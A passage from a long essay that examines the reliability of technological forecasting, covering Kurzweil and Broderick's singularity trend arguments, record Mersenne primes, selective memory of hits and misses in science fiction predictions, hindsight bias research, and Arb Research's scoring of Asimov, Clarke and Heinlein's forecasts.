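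Computing does have two advantages that transport lacked. Faster computers are a great help to engineers designing new chips, whereas a faster aeroplane does little to help them design a rocket. Kurzweil could also name possible successors to flat silicon chips: three-dimensional circuits, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. Some of these existed in laboratories, while Stine's only candidate was anti-gravity. A working prototype does not guarantee a cheap product, but it is better evidence than extrapolating a curve.

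The most direct reply to Kurzweil is that the overall curve is also an S-curve. Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve, which rules out runaway growth. He adds that growth can go only about ten times further from the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve, the point where it seems to turn upward.

The factor of ten comes from treating the knee as the point where an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential it resembled. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is 10 percent below that exponential, so a shortfall of that size implies that a factor of ten remains. But an exponential has no real knee, and data that don't yet show a shortfall put no upper limit on future growth. Modis may well be right that a ceiling exists, and Kurzweil also accepted one. They disagree about how far away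 it is, and a ceiling a million times above the present level would leave room for all the growth the trend argument requires.

Kurzweil thought the singularity would require software as well as hardware. He called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, and wrote that the software was even more important. He preferred to get the software by copying the brain, first by scanning frozen brains slice by slice, and later by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. He relied on his law again, expecting brain scanning to improve exponentially as gene sequencing had. His forecast for software therefore depends on a second trend, which has a much shorter history than the one for computing.

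### Why Broderick kept the Spike

Broderick was more critical of trend curves than most people who used them. In the *STINE* passage of *The Spike*, Broderick (1997) dismissed Stine's curves as "totally bogus", then asked whether this made the Spike a mirage too. He answered "Perhaps not." He thought Stine had applied the science fiction writer's principle "If this goes on" too trustingly, or perhaps as a deliberate provocation, rather than dealing in sheer fantasy. Broderick added that plenty of things are going on, and will not stop before they have changed the world forever.

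That passage states the conclusion without arguing for it. The argument comes elsewhere in the book, where Broderick takes up Vinge's question of what the first machine to match a human mind would build five months later. A machine that directs its own development could become superhuman very quickly by historical standards. Broderick could therefore reject Stine's curves without inconsistency, because vehicles don't design their own successors and the speed curve lacked the feedback he expected from intelligent machines. But he still had to rely on a trend to expect that computing would grow until such a machine existed.

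Broderick conceded that extending a current curve into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith". Nobody can know what an engineer will invent in ten years, let alone forty. He suspected that exponential curves might be artefacts of curve-fitting, and remarked that an exponential is the next curve to try when a straight line fails. He had an economic reason to expect continued growth in computing. Competition drives chip companies to pay for research in many directions at once, so he expected one of them to make the next advance, provided there was one to find, a condition on which Kurzweil's successors also depend.

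Broderick proposed a "bogosity" scale to express his doubts, a rough measure of how much wishful thinking, nonsense and salesmanship an idea contains. Evolution, relativity and quantum theory scored zero. The flat Earth scored 10, and cold fusion, two chemists' 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, scored about 9. Broderick gave the rising curve of scientific attainment toward the singularity a 5, at least for the moment. He had just given the same score to parapsychology and near-future nanotechnology, saying he was agnostic about both.

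Broderick's rating of 5 shows that he was cautious about the central trend of his own book, while Kurzweil wrote of confident prediction. The rating is not a probability of 50 percent, and Broderick offered no way to convert his scale into probabilities.

Broderick also reported several ways in which the Spike might never come:

- The curves might saturate, or collapse as an animal population does after outgrowing its habitat. Vinge hoped for better and expected computing trends to last another thirty years.
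- The mind might depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, as the mathematician Roger Penrose believed. Vinge answered that if neurons use some unknown physical effect, engineers can learn to use it too, though this might take extra decades.
- A general war might stop progress. In 1986 Vinge had told his readers that they would live through the singularity if no such war came.

None of these replies settles the matter. Vinge's answer to Penrose is the best, because it implies that Penrose's objection would delay the change rather than prevent it, but it works only if engineers can build the effect into a machine. Vinge answered the saturation objection with a hope and the war objection by making his forecast conditional.

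Daniel Clemmensen, a systems expert, is the boldest optimist in the book. He expected the Internet to produce a self-improving superintelligence by May 2006, but admitted that his account of accelerating thresholds was an analogy and not even a loose mathematical model. The economist Robin Hanson called the scenario wishful thinking, noting that people had been connecting computers for years with no sign of a takeoff. Broderick thought the date preposterous but was persuaded by Clemmensen's argument that nobody should believe any date set ten years ahead, including his own, because most of the necessary change would come in the final year.

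This is true only if growth is fast enough. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months makes about 37 percent of its total gain in the last year. To make more than half, it must double in less than a year. If Clemmensen was right about the speed, a lack of visible change ten years before the Spike would be no evidence against it, but a decade of impressive change would also be little evidence for it.

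In *Terrible Angels*, published eleven years after the revised edition, Broderick (2012) described people as haunting a century-old futurist dream, among broken power plants and a space shuttle taken to a museum. He thought this might be only a blip in a still-rising curve of change, which he now pictured much as Kurzweil did, as a series of accelerating S-curves that each replace the last as it flattens. He concluded from this that we cannot form reasoned expectations about the future at all. A believer in the Spike can consistently hold this view about life after superhuman intelligence, but not about the years before it, because predicting the Spike requires foreseeing them.

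### What Broderick claimed about earlier forecasts

Broderick made only modest claims about the record of past forecasters in *The Spike*, which some readers know as a defence of bold prediction. In the passage on Stine, he discussed FM-2030, a futurist and sociologist who had changed his name from F. M. Esfandiary, and listed predictions that FM-2030 had made in 1973.

| Broderick counted as right | Broderick counted as wrong or extravagant |
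|---|---|
| Fax machines | Hypersonic planes in the late 1980s, reaching any place on Earth in under forty minutes |
| Satellite cell phones | A dramatic postponement of ageing by 1985 |
| Something like the Internet | Artificial moons to control tides and floods |

He allowed that the planes were feasible, though impossibly expensive, and concluded that curves are "tricky things to interpret realistically". He did not claim that FM-2030, or futurists and science fiction writers in general, were right more often than wrong, and six predictions he picked from one man's work could not have supported that claim. All three successes are in communications, and none of the failures is. This fits the difference between computing and transport, but with so few examples it could easily be chance.

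Broderick gave other examples in both directions. He admired the Air Force speed chart but mocked Stine's extensions of it. He mentioned Arthur C. Clarke's view that forecasters go wrong through failures of nerve as well as failures of imagination, which attributes some bad forecasts to caution. But he never counted how often either failure occurs. His own sense of what was cautious could also mislead him. He described a 1996 British Telecommunications forecast as modest, though it predicted that the average western lifespan would reach 100 years by 2020.

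### The record primes

Broderick's most detailed test of a trend used the largest known prime number, which he treated as an index of computing power. The record prime had 909,526 digits in January 1998 and 2,098,960 by June 1999. According to Broderick, this was equivalent to doubling the number every eleven seconds for sixteen months. He judged from this evidence that the acceleration was itself increasing.

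The arithmetic is correct. Both record numbers are Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^p − 1, so raising p by one doubles the number. Between the two records p rose from 3,021,377 to 6,972,593, or 3,951,216 doublings. Sixteen months contain about 42 million seconds, so there was one doubling every 10.7 seconds.

But the size of the number is a poor measure of anything a computer did. A person who writes one digit per second makes the number ten times larger every second without ever writing faster. Adding digits at a steady rate always makes the number grow exponentially. Between the two records, the digit count rose by an average of one digit every 36 seconds, much more slowly than a person can type. It grew by a factor of 2.3 in sixteen months, which is a doubling about every thirteen months.

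However, the number of digits understates the work of finding a prime. The Prime Pages' *How Fast are the Primes Growing?* explains that the time needed rises roughly as the cube of the number of digits, because longer numbers take more time to test and are less likely to be prime. By that rule, finding the second prime would have taken about twelve times as much computing as finding the first, a doubling about every four and a half months. This very fast growth supports Broderick's point much better than his eleven seconds.

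The growth was too fast to be explained by Moore's law alone, and part of it came from volunteers joining the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which had started in 1996. Growth over the longer run looks quite different. The table below uses the digit counts in Caldwell's *The Largest Known Prime by Year*, with computing effort calculated from the cube rule.

| Period | Digits in the record prime | Digits doubled every | Effort doubled every |
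|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 to 1996 | 79 to 378,632 | 3.7 years | 15 months |
| 1996 to 2001 | 378,632 to 4,053,946 | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 2001 to 2024 | 4,053,946 to 41,024,320 | 6.9 years | 27 months |

Using a method devised by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, Broderick put the chance of a three-million-digit prime by November 2001 at nearly 80 percent. Michael Cameron, a GIMPS volunteer, found a prime of 4,053,946 digits on 14 November 2001, so the forecast came true if "by November" includes November. But the forecast extended only about two years beyond the latest data, and one success is not enough to tell whether 80 percent was the right figure.

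Extending the trend from the same years further would have given a badly wrong prediction. The number of digits in the record prime grew more than tenfold in the five years to 2001, then took almost twenty-three years to grow tenfold again. If the pace of 1996 to 2001 had continued, the record prime of 2024 would have had about 150 billion digits instead of 41 million. The slower pace of 1951 to 1996 would have given a fairly good estimate of a little over 70 million, too high by less than a factor of two. So Broderick mistook a short burst of growth for a trend that was speeding up.

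Luke Durant, a former employee of the chip company Nvidia, found the 41-million-digit prime in October 2024. GIMPS lists nothing larger on its site, which had news as recent as September 2026. The previous record had stood for nearly six years. Scientific American calls that unprecedented in the modern search, but in Caldwell's table the 1971 record lasted until 1978.

Something like Kurzweil's successor technology helped end the wait for a new record prime. Ordinary personal computers had found every record prime for 28 years, but Durant used graphics processors, chips designed to do many calculations at once. He rented them in data centres across seventeen countries when other customers had left them idle. Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number* reports that his year-long search cost about $2 million, so the new record reflects one man's money as well as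 better chips. Better software has also helped. In 2020 GIMPS adopted a way of checking results that removed the need to run every test twice, and expected this to nearly double the work the project could do.

Caldwell, who kept the list of record primes for many years, used to predict when new ones would appear. His predictions were reasonable in the early years of GIMPS, but the last was far off, and he has stopped setting dates. He now recommends that forecasters track how much computing the current participants contribute, since they will find the next prime.

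## The objection that hits are remembered and misses forgotten

Broderick printed three of FM-2030's failures beside three of his successes. Most accounts of science fiction's foresight mention only successes, usually the submarine, the atomic bomb and the flight to the Moon. Critics argue that such a list would exist even if the writers had no foresight, because they made a huge number of guesses and people repeat the correct ones.

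In a 2009 essay for the magazine Locus, the critic Gary Westfahl wrote that a literature with thousands of predictions is bound to get a few right by "the law of averages", and that the same principle keeps many psychics in business.

### Westfahl's fallacies and Robinson's guesses

Westfahl also tried to explain why most of the predictions failed. He surveyed failed predictions and traced them to seven assumptions, which he called the fallacies of prediction.

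| Fallacy | What the forecaster assumes | One of Westfahl's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universal wealth | Everyone will be able to afford the new technology | Domed cities with moving pavements |
| Replacement | A new method drives out the old ones | A 1928 story in which most people can no longer walk |
| Inevitable technology | If engineers can build something, people will use it | Atomic cars and jetpacks |
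| Extrapolation | A trend will continue in the same way | Totalitarian rule spreading across the world in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* |
| Analogy | People will use a new technology as they used an older one | Family aeroplanes that obey traffic signs in the sky |
| Universal stupidity | People will ignore an obvious danger | A population that grows until there is only standing room |
| Drama | Change comes from one great event or one person | A woman whose campaign restores marriage for love |

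Extrapolation bears most directly on the trend argument. Westfahl, Wong and Chan's *Science Fiction and the Prediction of the Future* (2011) reprinted the essay with a new example from "Where To?", the article in which Heinlein drew his curve of human achievement. Heinlein noticed that people were wearing less and less, and predicted that society would come to accept complete nudity. Westfahl answered that swimsuits keep getting smaller but show no sign of vanishing, so the amount of required clothing seems to follow a curve that approaches zero without reaching it.

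The fallacies of universal wealth and inevitable technology concern whether a new capacity leads to transformative change, since a machine can exist and still be too expensive or too dangerous for most people to use. Westfahl adds that devices don't get cheaper indefinitely. The price of a colour television fell steeply from the 1950s to the 1970s, then stayed near $200 for a long time. This price objection is weaker against computing than against domed cities, because Kurzweil's curve measures computation per dollar, which can rise while the price of a computer stays the same.

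The American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson doubts that a better method exists. In Scientific American he reviews the curves people fit to trends, including straight lines, hockey sticks, plateaus and cycles. Each fits something, but many processes run at once, at different speeds and often against one another. Nobody can reliably tell which curve applies until time has passed. He concludes that prediction means studying history and the present "and then—guessing". Robinson thinks science fiction writers are honest about this. He contrasts novelists, who charge ten dollars for a story about what could happen, with futurists, who charge ten thousand for a forecast of what will happen.

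Some successful predictions were accidental. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, another writer describes publishing a story, long before Facebook and Twitter, about a shadowy research centre that released false ideas and tracked their spread through the internet and television. The story now looks like a forecast of fake news, but the writer meant it as a parody and never thought it would come true. The writer believes that most of science fiction's correct predictions are also accidental.

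### Verne's Moon launch

Jules Verne's novel *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865) is one of the most famous hits. In it, Americans launch the first mission to the Moon from Florida with three men aboard, as NASA did in 1969. These matches look less impressive when compared with the rest of the plot.

| | Verne's novel and its sequel | Apollo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | A club of American gun makers, with public donations | The United States government |
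| Launch site | Florida | Florida |
| Crew | Two Americans and a Frenchman | Three Americans |
| Date | The 1860s | 1969 |
| Propulsion | A cannon 900 feet long | A three-stage rocket |
| Speed needed | About 24,500 mph | About 24,000 mph |
| Landing on the Moon | None | Yes |

Verne's cannon is a serious mistake. To reach 24,500 mph within 900 feet, the shell would have to accelerate at more than 20,000 g, which would kill everyone in it instantly. Apollo astronauts experienced about 4 g during launch. Verne's travellers also miss the Moon, circle it and fall into the Pacific. Admirers sometimes count the splashdown as another hit, though in the story it follows from a failed landing.

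Verne's choice of Florida is less of a coincidence than it seems. He wanted his cannon to point straight up at the Moon, which passes overhead only within about 28 degrees of the equator. In the United States of 1865, that left southern Florida and the southern tip of Texas, and in the novel the two states quarrel over the site. NASA also preferred a southern site, partly because the Earth's rotation gives a rocket more help there. So once Verne had picked the United States, he had perhaps a one in two or three chance of choosing the same state as NASA, rather than one in several dozen.

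Verne deserves more credit for the speed, because he got close to the true figure by using physics that astronomers already understood rather than by a lucky guess. But readers will call the novel a success if they score it on its launch site and a failure if they score it on how to reach the Moon. Verne never said which he wanted to get right, and as a novelist he had no reason to.

### Cartmill's atomic bomb

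Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline" appeared in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, seventeen months before Hiroshima. The atomic bomb was then one of the most closely guarded secrets of the war, and the story described a uranium-235 bomb in enough detail that a federal agent visited the magazine's offices.

John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, had given Cartmill technical background from unclassified scientific journals, so Cartmill didn't need a leak. Physicists had announced the splitting of uranium in 1939, and by 1940 they had published evidence that uranium-235 was the form that split most easily. Cartmill was right about the material, the need to separate it from ordinary uranium, and the enormous force of the explosion.

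He was wrong about how the bomb worked. In his story, a small charge breaks partitions and powdered uranium oxide runs together in the middle, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium metal into another. He was also wrong about who would have it. The story is set on another planet, where the Sixa and the Seilla (Axis and Allies spelled backwards) are at war, and the Sixa have the bomb. The hero has to destroy it before anyone sets it off, partly for fear that the explosion might spread and devastate the planet.

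"Deadline" described published physics accurately but was a poor forecast of the war. It did not extend a trend, and it was only slightly ahead of events, since American factories were already separating uranium when it appeared. Campbell had also published stories about other atomic weapons. In Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941), the United States ends the Second World War with radioactive dust. Whichever of these weapons had arrived first, the magazine would have had a story that seemed to predict it. Still, its writers showed some foresight in taking atomic weapons seriously when most people had never heard of them, even if they got the details wrong.

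### How guesses become a reputation

The process starts with a large number of guesses. In *what we can learn from paul the octopus*, the Canadian journalist Dan Gardner compares admiring a forecaster for one success to deciding that a lottery winner must be psychic. The winner's chance was tiny, but with enough tickets somebody had to win. Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winners of eight World Cup matches in 2010. If each pick was a coin toss, the chance of eight in a row was 1 in 256, high enough that newspapers looking all over the world for a lucky animal could plausibly find one.

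Nobody decides in advance what counts as a hit, and this choice can change a record a great deal. Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997), in *The Book of Predictions*, checked old forecasts by seven experts and counted a prediction as a partial hit if it came true late or only in part. Adding the partial hits raised the experts' score from 16 percent to 35 percent.

Vague wording also makes it easier to count a prediction as a hit. The American astrologer Jeane Dixon became famous for predicting the assassination of President Kennedy. *Jeane Dixon & the Jeane Dixon effect*, an entry in The Skeptic's Dictionary, quotes her prediction, printed in *Parade* magazine in 1956, that a Democrat would win the 1960 election and would "be assassinated or die in office though not necessarily in his first term". Dixon named nobody, and in 1960 she predicted that Kennedy would lose.

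Her forecast wasn't very unlikely, either. Three of the ten presidents from William McKinley to Dwight Eisenhower died in office, which suggests about a 30 percent chance of another death. Allowing for an even chance that a Democrat would win, the probability was around 15 percent. Tuerkheimer and Vyse think she used a well-known pattern, in which the presidents elected every 20 years from 1840 had all died in office. If so, her most famous hit came from extending a trend that had no cause. The pattern ended with Ronald Reagan, who won in 1980 and survived two full terms.

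Other Dixon forecasts were vague enough to fit almost anything. Ian and David, of the newspaper column The Straight Dope, cite her 1989 prediction that a shipping accident would make headlines in the spring. Believers matched it to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though a ferry sinking or a harbour collision would have fit equally well. Ian and David count about a dozen such successes among hundreds of wholly false forecasts.

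Finally, somebody has to retell the hits, and forecasters do much of this themselves. According to Westfahl, Campbell wrote after Hiroshima that readers of science fiction were now explaining the bomb to their neighbours, and he boasted again after Sputnik. Forecasters supply reporters with their hits, but reporters have to look for the misses. A hit also becomes news when the predicted event happens, while a miss often leaves no event to report. *The Great Depression of 1990* was a best-seller in the late 1980s, and no headline in 1990 announced that the depression hadn't come.

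St. Louis Beacon's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010) describes what the mathematician John Allen Paulos named the "Jeane Dixon effect" as the tendency to remember accurate predictions and forget the others. In *Books*, an extract from his *Innumeracy*, Paulos (1989) defined it more broadly as the tendency to remember vivid and personal events and therefore overestimate how often they happen. The Skeptic's Dictionary attributes the effect to the mass media, which exaggerate a few hits and ignore the misses. Selective memory and selective reporting can both contribute, because readers can remember only the predictions they have been told about.

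In one extreme case, a published list of predictions credited ten psychics with "past records" of being right more than two-thirds of the time. Skeptical Inquirer (1983) found that only one of 25 forecasts by members of the group for 1979 to June 1982 was correct.

### How people misremember their own forecasts

People also tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this with students in Israel. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students estimated the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

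After the trip, the researchers asked the students, who had not been warned, to write down the same probabilities again and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened. The main results come from 116 students who answered both times.

About three-quarters of the participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. Random errors would have put the share near one half. It was 67 percent when two weeks separated the two sets of answers, and 84 percent when the gap was three to six months. On a line fitted to the typical answers, an original estimate of 10 percent for something that then happened was remembered as about 58 percent, though some points on that line are based on only a few answers.

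The effect was much weaker for outcomes that students believed had not happened. Only 57 percent tended to remember those estimates as lower than they were, which could be due to chance. A chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) reports that the bias grew with time for both kinds of outcome, but the original figures show this only for events that students thought had occurred. For the others, the share fell from 64 to 51 percent.

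Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight*, credit this study and another by Fischhoff with starting research on hindsight bias, people's tendency to think after an event that they foresaw it or could have. Trying to avoid the bias doesn't seem to be enough. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which people could not correct for it even after researchers explained it and asked them to.

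This evidence applies only partly to science fiction, because the students were recalling private estimates, but anyone can look up what Heinlein published in 1952. Memory matters more for accounts like Stine's of the Air Force speed chart, which he published only after Sputnik.

Hindsight bias can also make a forecaster look worse. In another experiment in the CIA chapter, people read a short description of the war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. Those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Similarly, a reader who knows about Apollo may feel that a Moon landing was always likely, and give too little credit to someone who predicted it in 1940. Critics who find Cartmill's bomb obvious in view of the physics journals should allow for this bias.

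### The arithmetic of selective memory

A simple formula shows how far selective memory can distort a record. Let h be the true hit rate, a the probability that people remember a hit, and b the probability that they remember a miss. Among the forecasts that people remember, the share that came true is

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

If 20 of 100 forecasts come true, and people remember 80 percent of the hits but only 10 percent of the misses, they will remember 16 hits and 8 misses. The true hit rate of 20 percent will then look to them like 67 percent.

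The remembered odds of a hit equal the true odds multiplied by a/b. If the true odds are 1 to 4 and people are eight times as likely to remember a hit as a miss, the remembered odds are 2 to 1. Forgetting doesn't distort the odds if people forget hits and misses at the same rate. For the psychics' hit rate of 1 in 25 to be remembered as two-thirds, people would have to be 48 times as likely to remember a hit as a miss, so whoever compiled the psychics' past records probably also scored them generously. Nobody has measured a and b for science fiction, so the 67 percent is only an illustration of how much selective memory could inflate the hit rate.

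The number of guesses matters even if people remember everything. Suppose writers make 200 independent guesses, each with a 2 percent chance of coming true. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or a little under 2 percent. So the chance of at least one hit is about 98 percent, and on average there will be four.

One famous hit is therefore almost no evidence of skill. A group twice as good as these writers, whose guesses each have a 4 percent chance of being right, would have a 99.97 percent chance of at least one hit, but these writers were also nearly certain to have one. The total number of hits would be more useful, since the better group should average eight rather than four. A single forecast chosen beforehand would also be good evidence, because the better group would be twice as likely to get it right.

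Science fiction writers borrow from one another, so their guesses are not independent. If all 200 writers had copied one idea, the chance of a hit would be only 2 percent, but a hit would look like 200 hits. Many writers predicted nuclear power, for example, and listing them all makes one shared idea look like a large body of evidence.

The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed a way around these problems. He wants to know how good past thinkers were at prediction, and warns against choosing "those who are famous because they got some big things right". Choosing forecasters for their successes makes *a* much larger than *b* in the formula before anyone counts the forecasts.

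### Testing the critics in the same way

Some misses are easy to remember. People have joked about flying cars and jetpacks for decades, and the writer Daniel Wilson devoted a book, *Where's My Jetpack?*, to such failures. Dull predictions are forgotten whether they were right or wrong. Critics can build a one-sided list from the funny failures as easily as admirers can from the successes.

| True hit rate | Remembered rate if hits are eight times as memorable | Remembered rate if misses are eight times as memorable |
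|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 50% | 89% | 11% |

The Skeptic's Dictionary admits to choosing Dixon's misses selectively. It lists her forecasts of a world war in 1958 and a cure for cancer in 1967, and defends the choice by arguing that anyone who makes so many predictions will sometimes be right. This defense is fair in Dixon's case because her record also looks poor when other people check it, but it would not be fair to a forecaster whose record nobody had checked.

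The critics rarely count hits and misses. The essay on the fake-news story puts science fiction's misses at "as many" as its hits, apparently as a criticism and without any figures, but it would be impressive if half of all bold predictions about distant technology came true. Robinson did assess a whole list, Isaac Asimov's forty or fifty forecasts from 1964 about life in 2014, and judged a bit more than half of the specific ones correct. He was especially impressed that Asimov had foreseen how much population growth would dominate the next fifty years. Asimov made that forecast largely by following a trend, a method Robinson strongly doubts.

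One of the misses Westfahl listed has since become a hit. He illustrated the fallacy of analogy with Hugo Gernsback, the American editor and writer who in the 1920s imagined acres of solar panels turning to face the Sun and sending electricity to homes. Westfahl wrote that huge solar plants on the ground made little sense and that small units on individual buildings would be better. Many large plants now have panels that follow the Sun, and in the United States large solar plants generate more than twice as much electricity as small systems. A list of misses can go out of date when the forecasts had no deadline or a distant one, such as 2660, the year in which Gernsback set his novel.

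Westfahl identified the seven fallacies by looking at failed predictions, without checking how often the same assumptions led to correct ones. Stine assumed that trends would continue when he predicted near-infinite speed, but also when he correctly predicted that the number of circuits in computers would keep rising steeply. To show that extrapolation makes forecasts worse, Westfahl would have to compare the hit rates of forecasts that used it and forecasts that did not.

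Westfahl then made his own forecasts by denying other people's, such as that humanity would spread rapidly through the solar system or that human clones would overrun the world. He took the method from the newspaper columnist Jack Smith, who "counterpredicted" the wilder claims of psychics and, according to Westfahl, was always right. In the Los Angeles Times' *Whoops! Another Tiny Mistake. But Who's Counting?*, Smith explains his success with Paulos's remark that some unlikely event will probably happen, but any particular one probably won't. If each wild claim has a 2 percent chance of coming true, denying it succeeds 98 percent of the time and takes no skill. A high hit rate can therefore be as uninformative as a famous hit, unless the scorer also considers how difficult the forecasts were.

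Westfahl's more adventurous forecasts were that handwriting would come back, schools would return to the slide rule, and people would take up lip disks and stretched earlobes. He gave no dates, so nobody can show that the forecasts were wrong. He offered them half in fun, but many science fiction writers could say the same of their own predictions.

### What the objection proves

The objection succeeds against Stine's claim that science fiction writers predicted far better than scientists. Selective memory would produce examples like his whether or not the claim was true. Until someone also counts the failed predictions, the successful predictions of the Moon landing and the atomic bomb add no support to the trend argument.

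Remembering hits and forgetting misses leaves the true hit rate unknown, but it doesn't show that the rate is low. A low rate would be a reason to doubt the next bold forecast before looking at its details. Establishing a low rate would require counting forecasts chosen without regard to their success, rather than the critics' favourite failures or the admirers' favourite hits.

Selective memory also doesn't show that exponential growth will slow. Kurzweil's plot is based on the specifications and prices of real machines, not on remembered predictions, although people may well choose which curves to publish. Whether the growth continues depends on physics, money and engineering. A reader in 1961 who dismissed Stine's whole essay because science fiction writers are usually wrong would have been right about the speed of vehicles and wrong about computers.

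## How often the forecasters were right when all their forecasts are counted

Holden Karnofsky attempted such a count in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was taking up Tyler Cowen's challenge to look at past thinkers without picking those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To see whether earlier forecasters had done that badly, he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

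Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, reported Arb's verdict that the three writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either".

### How Arb Research made its count

Karnofsky chose the writers by remembering that people speak of a "Big Three" of science fiction and searching online for their names. He did not select them for good or bad records, which mostly meets Cowen's condition. One reader suspected that some selection remained, because a writer whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might not have stayed in the top three. Asimov and Clarke also wrote a lot of popular science, so their results may not apply to science fiction writers in general.

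Arb's researchers collected 475 digital files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They left out all fiction, so they didn't have to decide whether a novelist meant a pocket telephone as a forecast or just as part of the story. But this also means the results don't apply directly to the stories people have in mind when they credit science fiction with foresight.

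Arb's researchers searched the files by matching word patterns and by reading. They dropped forecasts unrelated to technology and hired contractors to help grade the rest, all in about eight weeks. A forecast scored 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. The graders also noted whether each forecast concerned technology alone or technology mixed with economics or culture. Most forecasts had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts.

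The graders rated each forecast's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the point was already generally known, and a 2 meant that experts agreed on it. A 3 was speculative but followed a trend, and a 4 went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed. A 5 was "prescient", with no trend to support it. People normally call a forecast prescient only if it came true, so graders who knew the outcomes may have rated correct forecasts as more difficult than incorrect ones.

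### What the count found

Karnofsky's tables cover forecasts for thirty or more years ahead. He calculated each writer's hit rate excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. In the last column below, they count as misses.

| Writer and type of forecast | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
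| Asimov, technology alone | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology alone | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology alone | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Arb's own figures for strict accuracy on technology, which also give no credit for near misses, were 57 percent for Asimov, 48 percent for Clarke and 36 percent for Heinlein, all slightly higher than those in the last column. The two sets need not match, because Karnofsky left out the forecasts with shorter horizons and Arb kept correcting its data after publication. The largest gap, Asimov's, amounts to two forecasts, since 13 hits out of 23 instead of 11 would give him 57 percent.

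Asimov made so few forecasts that his lead over Clarke may be luck. If his forecasts were a random sample, 11 hits out of 15 clear verdicts would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from a little under 50 percent to almost 90. Heinlein's 14 out of 34 would be consistent with anything from about 26 to 58 percent. Clarke's hit rate is more certain because he made 325 of the 458 forecasts, but that also means any combined figure for the three writers mostly reflects his record.

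All three forecasters did better on forecasts that involved only technology. Together they had 110 hits and 106 misses on those, or 51 percent correct. When a forecast also involved economics or culture, they had 61 hits and 112 misses, or 35 percent correct. This difference matters for the trend argument, which has to infer changes in how people live from a technical capacity.

Some of Asimov's best hits come from his 1964 list about life in 2014, which Robinson also graded. He wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by then, with a manned expedition being planned. He also expected people to study documents and read books on telephone screens, a forecast Karnofsky thought would have been impressive even in 2004. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and he expected a 2014 World's Fair, which was never held, where visitors would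 watch life-size ballet inside a slowly turning transparent cube.

Clarke wrote in 1950 that the first craft to survey the planets would probably be unmanned, with television equipment, and would not try to land. In 1960 he imagined huge factories, perhaps before the end of the century, using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea. Karnofsky found many of Clarke's hits less impressive than Asimov's because they amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting.

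### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's "pretty solid overall" and Heinlein's unserious and inaccurate. He concluded that their records were no reason to avoid trying to predict the distant future. He admitted that he had no benchmark for a good score, so he had to read the forecasts and judge how hard they looked. He also thought that far more work had gone into current AI forecasts than into the novelists' casual remarks. Even if the AI forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, he argued, being right on 50 percent of hard questions is enough to take them seriously.

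The software engineer Dan Luu, who published his own long study of futurists later that year, accused Karnofsky of rounding up, writing that a near miss is still a miss and should stay in the total. Counting near misses lowers Asimov's hit rate on technology by 25 percentage points and Clarke's by about 8. Part of that drop is unfair to the writers because Arb put near misses and truly ambiguous forecasts in the same category, and Luu himself would exclude the ambiguous ones. The hit rates he would accept must lie between those in the last two columns of the table.

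Luu's second objection was that many of Arb's hits were not forecasts. The graders gave full marks to a statement that something "may well" happen, to a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy, and to some forecasts that an existing trend would get stronger, such as Asimov's that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent. Luu would have left all of these out. Arb concedes in its report that the forecasts are usually vague and almost never give a year and a measurable threshold.

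Some of the individual gradings support him. One sentence in Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019 lists new jobs for the descendants of factory robots. Arb's graders split it into separate forecasts. They marked undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors right, and "cybernetic companions" wrong. The sentence therefore counted as four hits and a miss, though as a single forecast it would have been a miss or a near miss. For the crime fighters, the graders cited the robot that Dallas police used in 2016 to kill a gunman with explosives.

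The same book looks back on 1973 to 1993 as a time of no tangible progress in space exploration, and the graders marked this right too. It can be right only if Clarke meant human exploration, since the Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and the Voyager probes flew past all four giant planets between 1979 and 1989.

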